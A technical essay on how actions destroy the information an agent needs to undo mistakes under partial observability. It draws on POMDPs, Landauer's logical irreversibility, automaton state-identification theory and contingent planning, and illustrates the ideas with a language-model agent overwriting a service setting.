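# Information-destroying actions and irreversibility under partial observability

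## What it takes to repair a mistake when the world is only partly visible

An information-destroying action removes the last evidence an agent could obtain about which earlier state was the true one. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a planning program, or a language model that can run commands. The irreversibility these actions cause is easy to overlook because nothing has to break. The world can still return to its earlier state, but the agent can't restore it because it can no longer find out what that state was. This happens under partial observability, when an agent's observations do not fully reveal the state of the world. An agent that saw and remembered everything would always know what to restore.

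In a small example, a service has one numeric setting, which the agent believes is equally likely to be 30 or 60. The agent must set it to 45 for a test and then restore it. It can read the current value, write a value, or stop, and it succeeds if the final value equals the original. The agent always succeeds if it reads the value, writes 45, runs the test, writes back the value it read, and then stops.

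Suppose the agent skips the read and writes 45. The test runs fine. The service will still accept either 30 or 60, one of which is correct, but reading the setting now returns 45. The agent has to guess, and its best guess is right half the time.

### The example as a formal model

A state is a description of everything that bears on what happens next and on whether the agent succeeds. For the service, a pair of numbers is enough: the original value and the current value. The task begins in (30, 30) or (60, 60). Reading leaves the pair alone and returns the current value. Writing replaces the current value and returns only "ok". (A fuller model would also record whether the test has run and whether the agent has stopped, which changes nothing below.)

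The standard model for problems of this sort is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A classic source is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, who had in mind a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes takes a T-junction for an L-junction. Their model has six parts, written (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

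- S is the set of states. The service has six, since the original value is 30 or 60 and the current value is 30, 45 or 60.
- A is the set of actions: read, write 30, write 45, write 60, stop.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. In the example it is always 0 or 1. Writing 45 in (60, 60) leads to (60, 45) for certain.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. Stopping after the test earns 1 if the two numbers agree, and everything else earns 0.
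- Ω is the set of observations: "30", "45", "60" and "ok".
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. The hidden state must therefore include the setting's original value, because the goal depends on it, even if no file or memory cell still holds it. If the state were only the current value, which is all the service stores, stopping at 30 would earn 1 after some histories and 0 after others, and no function R(s, a) can do that. Such a model would also treat the agent as fully informed after the blind write, because the agent then knows for certain that the setting is 45, even though it has just lost the information it needed.

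A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The blind write does not lead to one, because from (30, 45) the agent can write 30 and stop, and from (60, 45) it can write 60 and stop. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2012) tests planning programs on a puzzle in which an agent crosses a grid where some squares hide monsters. In the more natural version, the agent can reach a dead end by walking into a monster's square and dying.

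### How a belief changes

Since the agent cannot see the state, it has to act on a belief state, which is either the set of states it considers possible or a probability distribution over them, given what it has done and observed. Kaelbling and colleagues use distributions. They reject the simpler option of tracking only the most probable state, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account to know when to stop and look at a map. With a properly computed distribution, the agent also doesn't need to keep its whole history, since more detail about past actions and observations would add no information about the current state.

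If b is the old belief, a the action and o the observation, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum moves the old probabilities to wherever the action takes them, which gives a prediction. The factor O corrects that prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

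In the first case, the agent chooses "read", starting with probability ½ on (30, 30) and ½ on (60, 60). Reading changes nothing in the world, so the prediction leaves both probabilities at ½. A reply of "30" has probability 1 in (30, 30) and 0 in (60, 60). Multiplying these by the predicted probabilities gives ½ and 0. Dividing by their sum, ½, puts probability 1 on (30, 30), so the agent now knows the original value.

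Now suppose the agent takes the action "write 45" from the same start. The prediction moves probability ½ from (30, 30) to (30, 45), and ½ from (60, 60) to (60, 45). The reply "ok" has probability 1 in both states, so the correction multiplies each by 1 and the belief stays at ½ and ½. A later read returns "45" in both states, so it doesn't change the belief either. The agent is as uncertain as it was at the start, but a read would have resolved that uncertainty then, and none of its available actions can now.

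The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out by accident. This omission produces wrong beliefs whenever actions change the world. In the example, an agent with that bug would write 45 and still believe the setting was 30 or 60.

Let p be the agent's probability that the original value was 30. After the blind write, restoring 30 succeeds with probability p and restoring 60 with probability 1 − p, so the agent's best chance of repair is the larger of the two. If the agent reads first, repair always succeeds. When reading carries no penalty, skipping it therefore lowers the chance of success by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is ½ at even odds but only a tenth if nine services in ten use 30. This is a simple case of a general result described by Kaelbling and colleagues: the value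 of a belief is lowest towards the middle, where the agent is most unsure and cannot fit its actions to the facts. They do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gain information, since in general every action does both. A write should therefore be evaluated in the same way as a read, including its effect on the agent's later chances of learning something.

Brafman and Shani represent a belief state as a set of possible states, without probabilities. After each action, the planner keeps only the states in which that action would have produced the observed reply, then applies the action to each of them. A plan is a tree that branches on observations, and it solves the problem only if it reaches the goal from every possible starting state. For the service, the tree that begins with "read" has one branch for "30" and another for "60", and both reach the goal. A tree that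 begins with "write 45" gets the same replies afterward whether the original value was 30 or 60, so it can't branch on that value. The number it finally writes is therefore wrong for one of the two starting states.

The two versions can lead to different conclusions. At p = 0.9, a blind write has a 90% chance of ending well under the distribution, but no plan is sure to work for every state in the set. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) combines the two. It permits an action only if the action passes a strict check over every state that is still possible, and it uses probabilities to choose among plans. The check is strict because a limit that holds on average may not hold in a particular run.

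### Goals that refer to the past

A restoration goal, such as "put it back," is to return something to its earlier condition, so success depends on the past as well as the present. Anyone who can see the setting can check a goal that is only about the present, such as "set it to 45."

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave such goals a formal definition. They wanted software agents that clean up after themselves, for instance by re-compressing any files they had to uncompress along the way. Their constraint restore(C) means that if C was true when the agent received its command, C must be true again once the whole plan has run, unless the command itself requires otherwise. (They also have a stricter constraint, dont-disturb, which forbids making C false at any step. Applied to the original setting, it would rule out the test altogether.)

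Their planner first finds a way to achieve the main goal. It then goes through the planned actions, and wherever an effect breaks a restore constraint, it checks whether the affected fact held in the initial state. If it did, the planner adds that fact as a new clean-up goal. For the service, writing 45 would make "the setting is 30" false. That fact held at the start, so the planner would add it to its goals.

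Repair here depends on looking up the initial state, and Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about it. They close by asking how to weaken that assumption. They also note that cleaning up is often easy in software because most actions have an inverse, as uncompressing reverses compressing. Without the assumption, "write 45" still has an inverse, but the planner cannot tell which clean-up goal to add.

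Even a checker outside the agent can fail to detect that a repair restored the wrong state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, defines recovery as returning from the current state to a particular earlier one. It tests for success by repeating the action that originally came next and checking whether the original next state results. Suppose the service's setting was originally 30 and the agent wrongly restores it to 60. Repeating "write 45" still produces 45, because the write merges the two settings, giving the same value and the same reply from either one. If the checker compares only the setting, the wrong repair passes.

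### Two senses of "reversible"

Repair requires a sequence of actions that would work and an agent that knows which sequence that is. Moore (1985), in *A formal theory of knowledge and action*, pointed out that most planning research assumed complete knowledge, and that without it an agent must check whether it has the information to carry out a plan as well as whether the plan's physical prerequisites hold. It must also be able to work out how to get information it lacks.

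An action is reversible in the world if, from every state it can produce, some sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. The right sequence may depend on the true state, which the agent may not know. The action is reversible for the agent only if the agent can restore the earlier state using what it knows or can still find out. This requires a single plan, which may branch on later observations, that works for every state the agent considers possible.

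"Write 45" is always reversible in the world, but the agent can reverse it only if it read the old value first or can look it up afterwards, for example in a log of changes to the service.

Sometimes an agent can undo a change without ever learning what it changed. In a small file-system task from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a background job toggles the lock on a file and announces the toggle without giving the new value. Toggling the lock again would restore its earlier state, whatever that was. The agent's own "lock" command leaves the file locked and returns "ok" whether or not it was locked before. If the agent has lost track of the file's state, locking it erases the information needed to restore that state, just as "write 45" erases the setting's previous value.

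Recent classifications of what language-model agents do tend to use the worldly sense of reversibility. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions by physical reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) comes closer to the distinction by splitting an agent's situation into a world state and an epistemic state (the agent's working text, beliefs and accumulated information). But it classes actions only by their effect on the world, so it puts a blind "write 45" in the same class as one that follows a read. It also treats the epistemic state as always recoverable, since one can cut the working text back to an earlier point. Doing so restores what the agent knew earlier, but can't supply something it never knew.

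### Where language-model agents fit

A language-model agent is a language model in a loop. The model receives the text of the task so far and produces a command, known as a tool call. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text. Tool calls are the actions and the returned text is the observation. According to Sah and colleagues, each call has a return that the agent sees and an effect on outside systems that it may not see, and the return may not reflect the effect. For example, a payment service may charge a customer 1,200 and the network may then drop the confirmation. The agent sees a timeout, tries again and charges the customer twice. It should have split its belief between "charged" and "not charged", and checked whether the charge had gone through before trying again.

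Sah and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on office-style workflows, running each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the trials they had completed normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Commercial models showed a similar gap. On a few workflows, repeating a call did no damage, either because it overwrote the same state again or because a database rule blocked it. "Write 45" is also harmless to repeat, because its result does not depend on the earlier value. For the same reason, the earlier value cannot be recovered from the result.

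Such an agent lacks an explicit belief state. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe it as a policy that maps the text of its history directly to an action. The full history in principle contains everything a belief would, but the model has to work out the belief again from the text at every call, and two histories that support the same belief can lead to different actions because they are worded differently. Their remedy is a separate module that updates the belief and shows the model only the resulting probabilities. This improved results on both of the problems they tried, but it requires the functions T and O in advance, which are easy to specify for a service with six states and much harder for a real file system. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), memory systems for these agents add another problem by storing conclusions from uncertain evidence as settled fact. If an agent guesses that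 the original value was 30 and saves "original value: 30", it cannot later tell from the note whether it read the value or guessed it.

If an agent read the setting before changing it, the original value is still in its working text, in the reply to that read. Unless another system kept a copy, the value exists nowhere else.

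## How an action destroys information

The blind write loses the service's original setting because it sets the value to 45 whether it was 30 or 60. Adding 15 would also have changed the setting, to 45 or 75, but anyone could recover the original by subtracting 15. A change therefore destroys information about the original value only when it turns different values into the same one.

### Operations without an inverse

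In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer called a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs. He argued that computers depend on logically irreversible functions. His main example is RESTORE TO ONE, which leaves a memory element at 1 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. "Write 45" is the same operation on a larger range of values.

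In Landauer's argument, the memory element is a particle that can rest in either of two wells, ZERO or ONE, with a barrier between them. The particle can be set to ONE without using up any energy if its position is known: someone who knows it is in ZERO can push it over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side, and someone who knows it is in ONE can leave it alone. But a computer normally applies one routine whatever the data, and Landauer showed that, without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest in ONE from either well. If one could, running the motion backwards would take a particle at rest in ONE to two different places, and the laws of mechanics allow only one. With friction, the single routine works and gives off a little heat.

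The two routines matter for a service setting, though the heat does not. An agent that knows the old value can follow a plan made for that value, whereas the blind write uses the same routine for both values.

Bennett and Landauer gave a more general definition in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985). An operation destroys information whenever it makes two previously distinct situations indistinguishable. Their example is a rubber ball dropped from a height of either one meter or two. Without friction, it would bounce forever, and an observer could always tell the starting height from the height of the bounce. With friction, each bounce is lower, and once the ball lies still, the two cases look the same. How much information an AND gate loses depends on its output. The gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 1 reveals both inputs, while an output of 0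 leaves three possible pairs of inputs.

Whether two cases are indistinguishable depends on what the observer can detect. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, and a physicist might argue that the molecules still move differently in the two cases, but no observer can use that difference. An agent can detect much less than a physicist can, so it can lose information that still exists. For example, an old setting may survive on a disk that the agent has no permission to read.

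Landauer also considered keeping enough of the input to make every step reversible. One device in the paper has three bits, p, q and r. If r starts at 0, the device replaces it with "p AND q" and leaves p and q unchanged, so the inputs can still be read. But a long program would fill the machine with leftovers from intermediate steps, and erasing them would be irreversible. Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973, as Bennett and Landauer describe. The machine keeps the leftovers until it has finished, someone copies out the answer, and the machine then runs backwards, using the leftovers to return to its original state. A careful agent follows the same order with the service, deleting its note of the old value only after writing that value back.

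### Merging

For an agent, what matters is both what happens to the world and what comes back. Let δ(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let λ(s, a) be the reply it receives. The action a *merges* two different states s and t if

δ(s, a) = δ(t, a) and λ(s, a) = λ(t, a).

For the service, take the state to be the value it currently stores. Four commands, the last two of them hypothetical, show why the definition needs both conditions:

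- "Read" leaves 30 and 60 where they are and returns different replies, so it merges nothing.
- "Write 45" takes both values to 45 and returns "ok" for both, so it merges them.
- "Add 15" returns "ok" for both but leads to 45 or 75, and a later read can tell these apart.
- "Exchange for 45", which writes 45 and returns the old value, leads to the same state from both but gives different replies. It merges nothing, although its reply is now the only evidence of the old value inside this small system.

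An action merges states s and t if it gives the same reply from both and leaves the machine in the same state. Every later action then has the same result whether the machine started in s or t, so no sequence of later actions can distinguish them.

The POMDP model of the service also kept the original value in the state, so the blind write leads to two different states, (30, 45) and (60, 45). But no sequence of actions gets different replies from them, and the agent doesn't see the success score, which is for whoever judges the task. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, call such states equivalent, and the usual first step in their field is to reduce a machine by combining its equivalent states. Reducing the model this way leaves only what the agent could find out, and the blind write then merges the two cases. The unreduced model is still needed to judge whether the repair was correct.

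### Moore's automaton

The service is an easy case because "read" reveals everything and changes nothing. Many systems have no such action, and the agent can learn about their state only by doing things that alter it. Edward Moore (not the Moore of *A formal theory of knowledge and action*) studied these systems in a 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, with machines. One of them has four states, two inputs and a display that always shows 0 or 1. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, give its diagram, which amounts to this table:

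| State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The tester has this table and can see the display, but doesn't know which state the machine starts in. If the display shows 1, the machine must be in state 4. If it shows 0, the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3.

For any two of these three states, some experiment can tell them apart. To separate states 1 and 2, the tester enters 0, which takes state 1 to state 4 (display 1) and state 2 to state 1 (display 0). To separate states 1 and 3, the tester enters 1, and the display shows 0 if the machine started in state 1 and 1 if it started in state 3. Either input separates states 2 and 3.

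Yet no experiment can identify the starting state among all three, because every experiment must begin with 0 or 1, and either input merges two of the states, making them permanently indistinguishable. If the tester begins with 0, states 1 and 3 both go to state 4, and the display shows 1 in both cases. If the tester begins with 1, states 1 and 2 both go to state 3, and the display shows 0 in both cases.

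If the machine happens to have started in state 2, a tester who enters 0 will see the display show 0 and can identify the starting state. A tester who already knew that the state was 1 or 3 could identify it with certainty by entering 1. Two copies of the machine in the same state would also be enough, because the tester could enter 0 on one and 1 on the other, and each starting state gives a different pair of displays.

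Calude and Calude compare this to the uncertainty principle in quantum physics, where measuring a particle's position disturbs its velocity. They also point out that the comparison fails in one respect, because the automaton starts in a definite state that someone could see by opening the case. This works only before the first input. Once the machine has gone to state 4, opening the case shows state 4, whichever state the machine came from.

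### Actions that keep the possibilities apart

Moore's machine shows that a tester sometimes cannot avoid losing information. Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, gave an efficient way to tell in advance whether a machine has this problem, at least when the tester has its full diagram. Their method checks whether the machine has an adaptive distinguishing sequence, a branching plan that chooses each input based on the outputs so far and always identifies the starting state.

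Their method relies on a condition that Soucha and Bogdanov (2020) restate in *State Identification Sequences from the Splitting Tree*. An input is valid for a set of states if any two states in the set either give different outputs or move to different next states. An invalid input therefore makes at least two states give the same output and move to the same next state. Because the tester has only one chance, a plan that must identify the starting state can never use an input that is invalid for the states it has yet to tell apart.

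Whether an action is valid depends on the set of possible states. "Write 45" is invalid for the set {30, 60}, but it becomes valid once the agent reads a 30, because the set shrinks to {30} and there are no longer two states to merge. In Moore's machine, input 0 is valid for {1, 2} but not {1, 3}, input 1 is valid for {1, 3} but not {1, 2}, and neither is valid for {1, 2, 3}.

The method builds what its inventors call a splitting tree. It starts with all the states in one block and keeps dividing blocks until each state stands alone. To divide a block, it looks for a valid input of one of three types:

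- The states in the block give different outputs, so the input divides the block immediately.
- The states all give the same output but move to states in different blocks. Since the method already has a way to separate those blocks, it can put this input in front of it.
- The states all give the same output and move together into a single other block. The input then becomes useful as soon as the method can divide that other block.

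If the method cannot separate every state from the others, no adaptive distinguishing sequence exists. If it can, the tester can turn the tree into one. Yannakakis reports in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that, for a machine with n states and d inputs, deciding whether such a sequence exists takes time at most proportional to dn log n, and the sequence needs at most on the order of n² inputs.

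Adaptivity makes a large difference. Lee and Yannakakis proved that the same question is PSPACE-complete, and so almost certainly intractable for large machines, if the tester must fix the whole sequence in advance. For some machines, even the shortest fixed sequence is exponentially long. One reason is that a fixed sequence has to be safe for every possible starting state, whereas an adaptive tester can use earlier outputs to rule out states that the next input would merge.

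Choosing the input that looks most informative right now can destroy a distinction that another input would have preserved. Soucha and Bogdanov describe a machine with five states, A to E, in which input a immediately separates B from the rest but merges A with D and C with E. A tester who needs to tell A from D should start with c, which gives the same output for both but moves them to states that the next input, b, can separate.

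This machine has no adaptive distinguishing sequence for all five states, so Soucha and Bogdanov use several incomplete sequences. When one of them runs into a merge, the tester resets the system, repeats the steps that led to the unknown state, and tries another sequence. This works in software testing because the tester can produce the same situation again. An agent that has overwritten a setting someone else made last year cannot repeat the events that led to that setting.

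*State Identification for Labeled Transition Systems with Inputs and Outputs* (van den Bos and Vaandrager, 2020) extended the method to systems that can produce outputs without waiting for an input, and tried it on five academic and industrial case studies. A plan that identified every state typically didn't exist, but the plans they built still separated at least 99% of the separable pairs of states. That figure leaves out pairs they call compatible, which a tester may be unable to tell apart. In one of their examples, two states can each produce the output x and move to the same third state, so the system can merge them without any input from the tester.

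The method's speed also depends on knowing the diagram and on each action having one definite result. Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed in *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines* that if results can vary, whether by chance or otherwise, finding out whether an adaptive plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, so no efficient algorithm can exist. An agent working on a real server has neither a full diagram nor fixed results, but it can still use the validity condition by checking, before an action, whether that action would send any two of the possibilities that still matter to the same place with the same reply.

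### Measuring the loss in bits

Merging is all or nothing for a given pair, but an action may merge some pairs and spare others, and some possibilities are likelier than others. Entropy puts these losses on one scale. If X is the earlier state and p(x) the agent's probability that it was x, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

It is zero when the agent is certain, one bit when two values are equally likely, and two bits when four are.

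An agent's uncertainty at a given moment is H(X | h), the entropy of the earlier state given its history h, meaning what it has done and observed and still remembers. This number alone can't show whether an action destroyed anything, because an agent that hasn't looked yet is just as uncertain as one that can no longer look. The better measure also counts everything still observable. For each plan the agent could follow from now on, take the uncertainty about X that it can expect to be left with at the end. The lowest of these values is the *residual uncertainty*:

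L(h) = min over plans π of H(X | h, O_π),

where O_π stands for the observations that plan π would bring. The minimum is there because, as Moore's machine shows, collecting one piece of evidence can rule out collecting another. An action destroys information to the extent that it raises L on average.

For the service, with 30 and 60 equally likely at the start, the numbers are:

| What the agent has done | Uncertainty now, H | Residual uncertainty, L |
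|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Read the setting | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Read it, then written 45 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Written 45 unread, no log | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Written 45 unread, while a log keeps the old value | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The same, then read the log | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The blind write destroys one bit if there is no log, even though the agent's own uncertainty doesn't change. A log prevents this loss because the agent can recover the overwritten value by reading the log entry.

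In Moore's machine, suppose the display shows 0 and states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Whichever input the tester enters first, it merges two of the three states. There is a two-thirds chance that the machine started in one of those two, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, and a one-third chance that the tester learns the starting state. The residual uncertainty is therefore two-thirds of a bit even before the tester enters an input. If the tester already knows that the state is 1 or 3, the residual uncertainty is zero, and entering 0 raises it to one bit.

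The number of bits an action destroys does not measure the harm it does. Suppose nine in ten services have a setting at 30 and the rest share one other value. Overwriting the setting without reading it destroys only 0.47 bits on average, but guessing the old value wrongly may still be disastrous. By contrast, a server that overwrites a random 128-bit session code at every restart loses 128 bits that nobody will ever want. To judge the harm, the agent has to consider what the lost information was for.

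### Why better reasoning cannot bring the value back

Greater capability would not let an agent work out the original setting after a blind write. Bennett and Landauer explain that the output of a computation is implicit in its input, so "no computation ever generates information." The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, is the precise version of this claim.

Let Y be all the evidence that remains, including the agent's memory, and let Z be anything the agent works out from Y by any method, including random guessing. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality is

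I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof takes a few lines. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The agent produced Z from Y alone, so Z adds nothing about X for someone who already has Y. This makes the second term on the left zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, because on average extra evidence never increases uncertainty. So I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y).

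After the blind write without a log, Y consists of a command to write 45, a reply of "ok", and a setting that reads 45. These are the same whether the original was 30 or 60, so I(X; Y) is zero, and so is I(X; Z) for every Z. Even a very capable agent will guess the original correctly only half the time, no better than a coin flip. Knowing that most services use 30 would improve the guess, but the agent's starting probabilities already included that knowledge.

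The theorem applies only if Y includes every remaining source of information about the old value. Suppose the overwritten setting limited how many requests the service handled at once, and last week's traffic graph goes flat at 30. A good agent might think to check the graph when a weaker one would give up. The write never touched the graph, so the residual uncertainty was zero all along. Intelligence makes no difference once no source is left, but an agent, or a person judging it, can easily overestimate a loss by forgetting a source.

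The inequality can also make recovery look easier than it is, because it ignores how hard the calculation is. Suppose a log keeps only a hash of the old value, a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from the value and very hard to reverse. If the only candidates are 30 and 60, the agent can hash both and see which one matches. If the old value was a random 20-character password, the hash still almost certainly fits only one password, so the entropy is close to zero, but the agent can't recover the password in practice because no computer could search through the candidates.

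### The last copy

Evidence about the original setting can be in the object itself (here, the service that stores the value), in a record such as a log entry or a backup, or in the agent's memory, which for a language-model agent is mostly its working text. An agent can lose any of these. Overwriting the object changes how the service behaves, so someone may notice. Deleting a record leaves the service running as before, and dropping something from memory changes nothing outside the agent.

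The definition of merging covers all three if the state includes the log and the agent's memory as well as the service. Clearing a log leaves the same empty log whether it contained 30 or 60. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the working text with a shorter summary, so it merges two histories that differ only in that number if the summary omits it.

Suppose the agent reads 30 and writes 45, and the service logs the old value. The object no longer holds 30, but the log and the agent's memory still do, so the residual uncertainty is zero. It remains zero when the agent clears old logs to free disk space, because the agent's working text still contains the reply to the first read. Later the working text grows too long and is replaced by the summary "changed the setting to 45 for the test". The summary omits the old value, so the residual uncertainty rises to one bit.

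Writing the 45, clearing the log and summarizing the text were each reasonable while another copy remained. Only the summary destroyed information, because it removed the last copy. If the agent had summarized the text first, clearing the log would have destroyed the information instead. Under this last-copy principle, whether an action destroys information depends on what other evidence survives when the agent takes it, so the action alone isn't enough to tell.

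Programs that each check for another copy of a value before deleting their own can still destroy every copy. Suppose one program clears logs, another removes old backups and a third summarizes the agent's text. If they all check at the same moment, each finds the others' copies and goes ahead, and all the copies disappear. The checks work only if each program finishes checking and deleting before the next one starts, or if one copy is protected from deletion.

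Counting copies can also mislead in other ways. Moments after the write, a mirror that repeats every change to the service will also show 45, so it was never a separate copy of the old value. A count can also miss information that is split across files. An encrypted backup is useless without its key, and the key is a random number that contains nothing about the setting. Someone who searched both files would not find the old value, but deleting either file would destroy it.

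### When merging helps

Merging is often what an agent wants. Landauer observed that losses in a circuit are useful because they standardize signals. One computer design from the time combined three signals by a kind of majority vote. The combined signal was three times as strong when all three matched as when one differed. Without losses to even out this difference, it would carry over into the next vote and could build up over several cycles. Bennett and Landauer make a similar point about an imaginary computer built from colliding billiard balls. A device that nudged stray balls back on course would erase information about how far they had strayed, but without some such device, errors would soon ruin the computation.

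In automata theory, a synchronizing sequence is a sequence of inputs that takes a machine to one known state from every possible start. Sandberg (2005), in *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences*, gives an example from factories, where robots often need parts to arrive facing a particular way. Cameras and sensors are expensive, so the factory can instead push each part between two walls, from a well-chosen series of directions, until it faces the right way regardless of its original orientation. A reset button is a synchronizing sequence of length one. So is "write 45", which leaves the service ready for the test whether it started at 30 or 60.

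Unlike a synchronizing sequence, a homing sequence may leave the machine in different final states, but the outputs always show which one it is in. Sandberg gives the example of a four-state machine that has no synchronizing sequence. After the inputs a and b, two of the four starting states give the same output, 01, and lead to the same final state. A tester who sees 01 therefore knows the machine's current state but can never find out which of the two states it started in.

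Merging states does no harm when the goal is to learn the current state, and the standard way to build a homing sequence takes advantage of this. The method repeatedly picks two states that the machine might now be in and applies inputs that separate them. If those inputs also merge another pair, there is one fewer possibility to deal with. The same merge would make a search for the starting state fail, which is why the two tasks differ so much in difficulty. Every reduced machine with n states has a homing sequence of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs, but many have no plan that identifies the starting state. Moore's machine is one of these, although a single input, together with the display, is enough to identify its current state.

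Merging states can make a restoration goal unachievable, because the goal depends on which state the agent started in. If a sequence of actions takes s and t to the same state with the same replies, whatever the agent does next will have the same result in both cases, so the agent can't return to s in one and to t in the other. For the service, "write 45" reduces the agent's uncertainty about the current setting from one bit to zero. If there is no log, it also raises the residual uncertainty about the original setting from zero to one bit.

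An agent can learn both the starting state and the final state if the replies preserve the information that the machine loses. "Read, then write 45" is a synchronizing sequence because the service always ends at 45. It also identifies the starting state because the read returns different replies for 30 and 60.

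## Belief states from which no plan is sure to succeed

After the blind write, the agent believes that the service is in (30, 45) or (60, 45). Either state is easy to repair, but no single plan repairs both. The agent has therefore reached a belief-state dead end, a belief state from which no plan is sure to reach the goal, even though neither state in it is a dead end.

### Connected and belief-connected problems

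Brafman and Shani ran into this difficulty when they tried to prove that their planner, SDR (Sample, Determinize, Replan), always reaches its goal. Planners that work out their plans as they go are known to get stuck in dead ends, so the proof had to exclude them. Brafman and Shani call a problem *connected* if the agent can reach a goal state from every state it could get into. This condition turned out to be too weak, and they give a small example to show why.

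There is only one fact, p, and the agent doesn't know whether it is true and can't observe it. The agent's only action, "flip", reverses whether p is true. The goal is for p to be true. This problem is connected, because the agent is never more than one flip away from the goal. But the agent starts with two possibilities, "p is true" and "p is false", and each flip only swaps them. Both remain after any number of flips, so the agent never knows that it has succeeded.

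The stronger condition is about belief states. A problem is *belief-connected* if, for every belief state b that the agent could reach and every state s in b, when s is the true state, some sequence of actions would take the agent from b to a belief state containing only goal states. Every belief-connected problem is connected, but the flip problem is connected without being belief-connected.

The service is another example, though its dead end has a different origin. In the flip problem, the agent starts in a belief-state dead end, so no action caused it. A flip merges no states, and a second flip undoes the first. With the service, the agent starts in a belief state from which it can be sure of success by reading first, and the blind write takes it to one from which it can't. Merging would even help in the flip problem, because an extra action that set p to true, whatever its previous value,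 would merge the two possibilities and achieve the goal at once.

The blind write removes the means of shrinking the belief state without making it larger. Brafman and Shani point out in *A Multi-Path Compilation Approach to Contingent Planning* that the number of possible states never grows when actions have fixed results, because observations rule states out and nothing brings them back.

The same paper gives a quick check that identifies some of the cases where no plan is sure to succeed. A plan that works from every starting state can exist only if, for each pair of starting states, either some plan tells the two apart or some plan reaches the goal from both. The pair (30, 45) and (60, 45) fails the check because no plan does either. Passing the check does not guarantee that a plan exists. If the goal is to name the state in which Moore's machine started, each pair among states 1, 2 and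 3 has an experiment that tells the two apart, but no single plan works for all three.

### What SDR can guarantee

In its idealized form, SDR keeps a complete list of the possible states. It picks one and assumes that every observation will be what that state would produce. Under this assumption, it looks for a plan that ends with the agent knowing the goal holds. It follows the plan until an observation contradicts the assumption, then removes the states ruled out by that observation and plans again.

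Brafman and Shani proved that this procedure reaches the goal in a finite number of steps in any belief-connected problem, provided that its planner always finds a plan when one exists. Each round either reaches the goal or eliminates at least the state that SDR had picked, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states that were possible at the start. Belief-connectedness ensures that a plan still exists at the beginning of each round.

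A variant of the service shows what can go wrong without that condition. Suppose the original setting is 30, 60 or 90, and one command sets the value to 45 and reports only whether the old value was 30. If SDR assumes the old value was 30, its best plan is to use this command, run the test and write 30, which is one step shorter than reading first. If the command returns "no", SDR has eliminated 30, as the proof requires, but the setting is now 45 whether it was 60 or 90 before, and SDR can no longer find out which value to restore. Reading first would have worked in all three cases.

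The version of SDR practical for large problems considers only a sample of the possible states, and it loses the guarantee even in belief-connected problems. It checks each action against the full belief state before taking it, so it never attempts an action that might be impossible. But it may keep producing plans that fail for states outside its sample, and so make no progress. Brafman and Shani note that SDR regains the guarantee if, whenever a state exposes such a failure, it adds that state to the sample.

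### Asking a person for help

A robot in a belief-state dead end could ask someone for help, and the help it needs depends on what has gone wrong. Andrés Franch (2017), in *Asking Human Help in Contingent Planning*, describes three types of dead-end belief state:

- Every state in the belief is itself a dead end.
- Some of the states are dead ends and others are not, so the robot has a plan that might reach the goal but might not.
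- Some or all of the states are solvable, but the robot is too uncertain to act. (A planner of this kind takes an action only if the action is possible in every state it considers possible.)

The proposal is for a person to change the world, for instance by opening a door for a robot locked in an aisle, when the belief includes real dead ends but the robot can still act, or when every state in the belief is a dead end. When uncertainty alone has stopped the robot, the person makes the missing observation. The planner treats the person's observation as one more available action. It has looser preconditions than the robot's own observations and a high cost, so the robot asks only when it has no lower-cost way to be sure of succeeding. In preliminary results, this let the planner solve problems that were otherwise unsolvable. *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help* (Andrés, De Barros and colleagues,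 2018) later applied the idea to problems in which every course of action has some chance of reaching a dead end. Planners usually maximize the chance of avoiding a dead end and give up if that fails, whereas this one has the robot ask for help.

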